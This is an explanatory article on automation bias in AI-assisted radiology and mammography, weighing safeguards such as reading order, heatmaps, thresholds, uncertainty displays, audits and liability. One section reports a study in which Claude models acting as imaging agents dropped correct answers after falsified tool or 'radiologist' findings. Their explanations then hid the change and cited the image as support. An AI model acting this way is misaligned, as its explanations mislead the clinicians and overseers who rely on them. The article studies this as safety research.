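In January 2025, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommended four AI products to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care while researchers collect more evidence. A health professional still interprets each X-ray, so an AI negative is not the final result.

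Chest X-rays are the clearest example of autonomous reporting in radiology. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a European CE mark for ChestLink, which can issue reports on X-rays it classifies as normal and leave the rest to radiologists. The CE mark allows the company to sell the software for this purpose, but hospitals must still follow national rules on who may report a scan.

Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested AI software on chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones. Using it would have spared radiologists only about 8% of the X-rays. The all-clear was not very reliable despite the high sensitivity, because most of these patients had an abnormality. Of the 130 X-rays the software cleared, 10 were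 abnormal, or one in 13.

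## Which safeguards make readers look again?

Where a person still reads every scan, hospitals can try to stop an AI's all-clear from making the reading worse. Researchers have proposed making readers decide before they see the AI's result, adding heatmaps or warnings of uncertainty, marking more regions, and using a second AI to check the first. Others propose training, audits and legal measures. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards on scans that an AI had wrongly cleared, and several would use up much of the time the AI was meant to save.

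### The Milan experiment

A 2026 study in *European Radiology*, led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, tested both reading order and heatmaps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations, half of them from malignant cases, in three rounds at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with an AI's recommended BI-RADS category, and finally with the recommendation and a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, making them wrong but still plausible.

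In half of the altered readings, the recommendation appeared before the radiologist had decided, and in the rest it appeared afterwards, when the radiologist could revise the decision.

| | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Shown first: reader followed the wrong advice | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Shown second: reader wrongly revised a correct reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

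Heatmaps appear to reduce both kinds of error, though by less in the researchers' statistical models than the halving seen in the raw rates. The adjusted odds ratios were 0.56 for advice shown first and 0.61 for advice shown second. Applying these ratios to the error rates without heatmaps gives about 24% for both, compared with the observed 17% or 18%.

The fixed order of the rounds could explain part of the remaining gain. Before seeing the heatmaps, the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and spent a round with an AI that was often wrong. A month's break may be long enough to forget individual images, but a general impression that the AI is unreliable could easily last, and it would make readers follow the advice less often with or without a heatmap. Bernstein and colleagues' 2023 experiment has the same problem, because the session with boxes also came last.

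Radiologists' accuracy on the unaltered cases rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. Practice and correct advice from the AI probably also explain part of the gain.

Like the percentages from Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, these figures combine falsely reassuring recommendations with falsely alarming ones, so they are not miss rates. Some readers would also have chosen the altered category without any advice, since radiologists often disagree about neighbouring categories.

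Experience gave readers limited protection against wrong AI advice. When the advice was shown first, the two least experienced radiologists followed it in 25 of 60 readings (41.7%) and the two most experienced in 18 of 60 (30.0%). Pesapane's team says the experiment shows that readers are vulnerable and that a display can change this, but warns against using it to estimate how often readers go wrong in real screening.

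### Reading before the AI's result appears

In his article on training residents, Pesapane calls reading the images before seeing any advice "the cheapest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer". His own experiment provides little support for this claim. Wrong advice swayed the radiologists in 65 readings when they saw it first and in 61 when they had already reached their own conclusions.

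The comparison may even make reading first look more effective than it is. The 33.9% is a share of all 180 altered cases, but radiologists could abandon a correct answer only where their first reading was correct. If their first readings were right 86.2% of the time, as on the unaltered cases, they were right on about 155 of the 180 and abandoned the correct answer after seeing the AI result in 39% of those.

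Reading the scan before seeing the AI result should work better against searches cut short than against findings wrongly dismissed. An all-clear cannot shorten a search that is already finished, but it can still lead a radiologist to dismiss something they have seen. Conti and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a radiologist is worried by subtle spiky edges on a lesion but reports it as probably benign after seeing that the AI has given it a low score. A biopsy later shows invasive cancer. Reading first would not have helped that patient, because the radiologist had already noticed the spiky edges.

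Some evidence from trainees is more favourable. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology residents read 112 mammography examinations without AI and then reconsidered them with its output. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings of individual breasts, and raised it more often than they lowered it. Their sensitivity for breasts that experts had put in category 4 or above, which normally means a biopsy, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. But the residents were compared with expert opinion rather than biopsy results, and the overall figures do not show how they did on examinations where the AI had missed something.

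A stricter rule would protect findings the reader has already made by withholding the AI result until the reader has committed to a decision, and by not allowing a negative result to cancel a recall after that. Screening programmes already use parts of this rule. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists assessed the mammograms before they saw the AI's results, and PRAIM's alert appears only when a reader has dismissed a suspicious examination.

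The rule would lead to more false alarms and take readers more time. In Gommers's second experiment, seeing the AI's result roughly halved recalls of healthy women whose scans the AI had cleared, and a programme that ignored AI negatives would lose that improvement. Readers could no longer use the all-clear to finish sooner, and they would also need time to record their first decision. If recording took five seconds per scan, the 6,000 cleared scans in the earlier example would add more than eight hours of work for each reader.

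The record would also need to include what the reader plans to do next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the simulation of wrong risk estimates described earlier, trainees' accuracy in choosing the next step fell significantly when the AI was wrong, but the fall in their BI-RADS accuracy was not statistically significant. A system that stored only the BI-RADS category would have missed much of the AI's influence.

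### What can a heatmap show when the AI finds nothing?

The Milan experiment used Grad-CAM, a common technique for making heatmaps. Grad-CAM works backwards from the AI's answer to estimate which parts of the image influenced it most. It produces a coarse overlay that is brightest where the influence was greatest.

If the AI gave a tumour a score just too low to report, a heatmap might still highlight the right place and lead the reader to it. If the tumour had no effect on the AI's calculation, the heatmap will be dark there, and any bright area will be somewhere else, which could draw attention away from the cancer. The reader of a cleared scan cannot tell which has happened.

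The Milan experiment probably made it unusually easy for heatmaps to reveal wrong recommendations. The researchers altered the recommendation after the AI had analysed the image, so the heatmap presumably still reflected the original analysis, which was often right. A reader could see a bright spot on a lesion beside a recommendation that understated its significance, and doubt the recommendation. When an AI really misses a cancer, the recommendation and the heatmap come from the same mistaken calculation and are likely to agree.

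Heatmaps are not very accurate even when there is a tumour to mark. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of methods for explaining an AI's output. In one study, the brightest point on the heatmap fell inside a radiologist's box around the lesion 41% of the time with Grad-CAM, and 30% and 35% of the time with two related methods. These figures barely improved when the study counted only cancers that the AI had correctly identified. Methods designed more specifically for mammography scored up to 64%.

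None of the 14 studies tested whether explanations changed what readers did, which makes the Milan experiment valuable despite its weaknesses. An older experiment outside that review, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, had four readers judge whether lesions were benign or malignant. The researchers had cropped the images around each lesion, so the experiment tested only the readers' judgement and not their ability to find lesions.

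Pesapane advises trainees to treat a heatmap as a reason to look again and never as reassurance, because the heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing. This is sound advice for a scan the AI has cleared, but it means a heatmap that shows nothing of interest is of little use.

### Lower thresholds

Another option is to make the AI clear fewer scans. Taib and colleagues conclude from their experiment with NHS readers that developers should calibrate thresholds for AI-assisted reading, because cancers the AI missed impaired the readers' performance. The same readers coped well with false marks. If that holds in practice, a false mark does less damage than a missing one, and developers should accept more false marks than they would for software working alone.

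According to Bernstein and colleagues' figures, lowering the Mirai risk model's threshold from 0.20 to 0.05 would remove the all-clear from 44,093 examinations, 174 of which had cancer. Readers would have to read about 253 more scans without an all-clear for each cancer that was no longer wrongly cleared. *TRUST* (2026) describes a method that builds the criterion for dismissing a scan into the model's training, instead of choosing a threshold afterwards. A better model could improve the trade-off between wrongly clearing cancers and withholding the all-clear from cancer-free scans, but would not remove it.

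Marks meant to make readers look again can fail if there are too many of them. Older CAD systems marked so much harmless tissue that readers had to dismiss most of the marks, and readers who get used to doing this may dismiss a correct mark too.

A lower threshold also makes the remaining all-clears more trustworthy. A rational reader would then demand stronger evidence before overruling one, so the few cancers left among the cleared scans would be harder to catch. Taib and colleagues did not test the same readers at two thresholds, so we do not know how large this effect would be.

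### Displays of uncertainty

An AI could also warn readers when its negative result is unreliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The system sorts mammograms into three zones. Positive AI results are reliable in the rule-in zone, and negative results are reliable in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, the system suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

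| | Without AI | Standard AI | AI with uncertainty zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

The researchers seem to have tested readers, because they compared the system with unassisted interpretation and Bahl called for "larger reader studies". However, Hall does not give the number of readers, and reports the new system's sensitivity as 95% in one place and 93% in another. Specificity and the AUC did not differ significantly between the three ways of reading. Because sensitivity rose so much without a clear change in the AUC, readers may have become more willing to recall women, or the study may have been too small to measure the AUC precisely.

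The test set was also very unlike screening. Without AI, readers had a negative predictive value of 66.4%, so about a third of the women they cleared had cancer. In a screening programme that share is well below 1% even with a poor reader, so the improvement to 94.6% cannot happen there.

Uncertainty warnings help only if the AI is uncertain about the cases it misses. If it confidently clears a scan that shows cancer, labelling that result "reliable" reassures the reader more than an unlabelled result would. A warning may also fail to help when it does appear. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, telling clinicians that the AI was deferring to them did not reduce missed treatment.

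Hybrid reading avoids the second problem by changing who reads the scan. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch simulation in which the AI decided alone when it was confident and two radiologists read the rest. The data covered 41,469 past mammograms, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers. The researchers chose the thresholds using half of the women and evaluated them on the other half. Hybrid reading directs radiologists to doubtful cases, but no human would examine a cancer that the AI had confidently cleared. It is therefore a form of rule-out and needs the same evidence.

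### A second AI as checker

A hospital could run a second AI on the scans the first has cleared and send any disagreement to a reader. This example assumes that the second AI has the same accuracy as the first in the earlier example, with 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity, and that the two make errors independently. Of the 6,000 cleared women, the second AI would flag nearly all 3 with cancer, along with about 2,400 who were healthy. Readers would have to examine about 800 extra scans for every cancer found. Real systems would do worse, because a tumour faint enough for one AI to miss is often hard for another to detect.

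The checker must also be independent of the result it is checking. In an August 2026 pilot study, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia tested how easily a false finding sways general-purpose AI models. They gave four of Anthropic's Claude models yes-or-no questions about 20 radiology images. Each model worked as an agent, meaning it could use other software while it reasoned. It first answered from the image alone, then answered again after receiving a finding that the researchers had reversed, presented either as the output of an image-analysis tool or as a statement from a radiologist. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

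| Model | Correct first answers | Abandoned after false tool output | Abandoned after false statement from a "radiologist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

Roy and colleagues separately report the cases in which the false tool output marked a real finding as absent, the equivalent of a wrong all-clear. In these cases, the models gave up their correct answers 87.5%, 50.0%, 16.7% and 16.7% of the time, in the order of the table. These percentages are based on very few cases, and the last figure, for Opus 5, can only be one case out of six.

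The low rates for the newer models are less reassuring than they look. Sonnet 5 did not call the tool in 7 of its 15 cases, so it never received the false finding. It accepted the false finding in 3 of the other 8 cases (37.5%). Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's output was true or false, so it may not have used the tool's output. That independence would be useful in a checker that read images well, but Opus 5's own answers were right only 72.2% of the time, on questions where guessing would be right about half the time.

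Roy and colleagues found that in nearly every group of cases where the models changed a correct answer to a wrong one, none of the explanations mentioned a conflict. For example, Opus 5 first described a patient's diaphragm as normally curved. After the radiologist's supposed statement, it reported that the curve had been lost and cited the image as evidence. Someone reviewing only the second explanation would see a confident reading of the scan and couldn't tell that the answer had changed.

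Instructing the models to check automated findings against the image reduced the error rate from 83.3% to 50.0% for Haiku 4.5 and from 20.0% to zero for Sonnet 5. None of the reductions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The researchers used only 20 of the 251 questions they had planned, and the false statement from the radiologist differed from the tool's output in format as well as source, so the study cannot show why the models were influenced more by the statement. All four models had given an answer before they received the false finding, and most of the errors came from letting them revise it. Anyone using such a model as a checker would be safer keeping its first answer and having ordinary software compare it with the other AI's result.

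### Training

Most proposed training is meant to help readers understand the AI better. Dratsch, who led the 2023 mammography experiment with planted errors, told RSNA that it could help to show users the probability of each output, teach them how the system reaches its results, and make them feel accountable for their own decisions. In an editorial on the same experiment, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, Pascal Baltzer recommends continuing training, performance benchmarks and constant feedback. Pesapane adds that trainees should learn to distinguish a score from a probability. A score of 87 does not mean that the patient has an 87% chance of cancer.

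Knowing that an AI can be wrong is weak protection. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that their monitoring aid was fallible and still missed events because of the aid. Training might help more if radiologists practised on cancers that the AI had missed and got immediate feedback. Pesapane's team proposes similar training, built around the AI's common failures and cases where humans and AI disagree, but their experiment did not test it.

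Pesapane also wants radiologists to log a brief note each time they overrule the AI or change their own reading to match it. After a year, a department would know a good deal about the AI's false alarms and the misses that readers caught. But the log would leave out missed cancers that both the reader and the AI called normal, which are the errors that over-reliance produces.

He also advises trainees to notice when they are reading faster, though he says automation bias is "invisible from the inside". Instead of relying on radiologists' impressions, a department could check its viewer logs and investigate if the time spent on AI-cleared scans falls sharply.

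### Audits after software updates

In her editorial on the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, Clauser favors checking the AI itself. According to Hall, Clauser argues that each institution should regularly test its system on a separate set of images that represents its own patients, because readers may not notice if the AI performs worse after an update to the AI or the mammography machine.

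Kelly and colleagues found that newer mammography machines helped to almost double the share of women that Google's software flagged. Staff will soon notice an increase that large. But if an update made the AI clear more scans than it should, readers would mainly notice that their work had become easier.

A test set can reveal a drop in the software's sensitivity much faster than a search for misses among routine scans, where a programme might have to check about 6,000 cleared mammograms to be likely to find even one. Suppose a hospital keeps 100 mammograms with confirmed cancer, and its software normally detects 95% of such cases. The hospital runs every new version on the set and investigates if it misses ten or more cancers. If sensitivity had fallen to 85%, the test would have about a 94% chance of detecting the problem. If sensitivity had not changed, the chance of a false alarm would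 be about 3%. Once the images are assembled, the test takes almost none of the radiologists' time because the software does the reading.

A hospital can use old images to check the effect of new AI software, but not of a new mammography machine, because the images did not come from that machine. To check the new machine's effect, the hospital would have to track how the share of cleared scans changes after installation and collect new test cases as doctors confirm cancers.

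Not every hospital could build its own test set. Health Imaging describes a study by Chen and colleagues that tested an AI on PERFORMS, a scheme that assesses human readers of mammograms. The researchers suggest that such schemes could be used to monitor AI regularly in much the same way. The PERFORMS sets are small and deliberately full of difficult cases, so they are better for comparing successive software versions than for estimating how the AI will perform on local patients.

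An audit limits the number of wrong all-clears that readers see and lets them find out if their trust in the AI is out of date, but it does not make them search a particular scan more carefully.

### Liability and legal duties

Radiologists have legal reasons to agree or disagree with an AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the US public to act as jurors in hypothetical cases where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. The mock jurors were more likely to side against the radiologist if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. When the AI had also missed it, they judged the radiologist about as harshly as when no AI was used.

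If real juries behave the same way, a radiologist takes a greater legal risk by dismissing an AI's positive result than by accepting a false negative. That could encourage unnecessary recalls on flagged scans. On cleared scans, the radiologist could still be sued over a missed cancer, so they would have the same legal reason to search carefully as before. But jury verdicts are very rare and come years after the reading, and they will not deter a radiologist who doesn't realise they are searching less.

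Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to disregard or reverse that output. The high-risk category includes AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval, as much diagnostic imaging software does. These duties were postponed and will apply to such devices from August 2028.

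A hospital that warns its radiologists about automation bias and leaves every final decision to them may still not know whether they search the scans that the AI has cleared.
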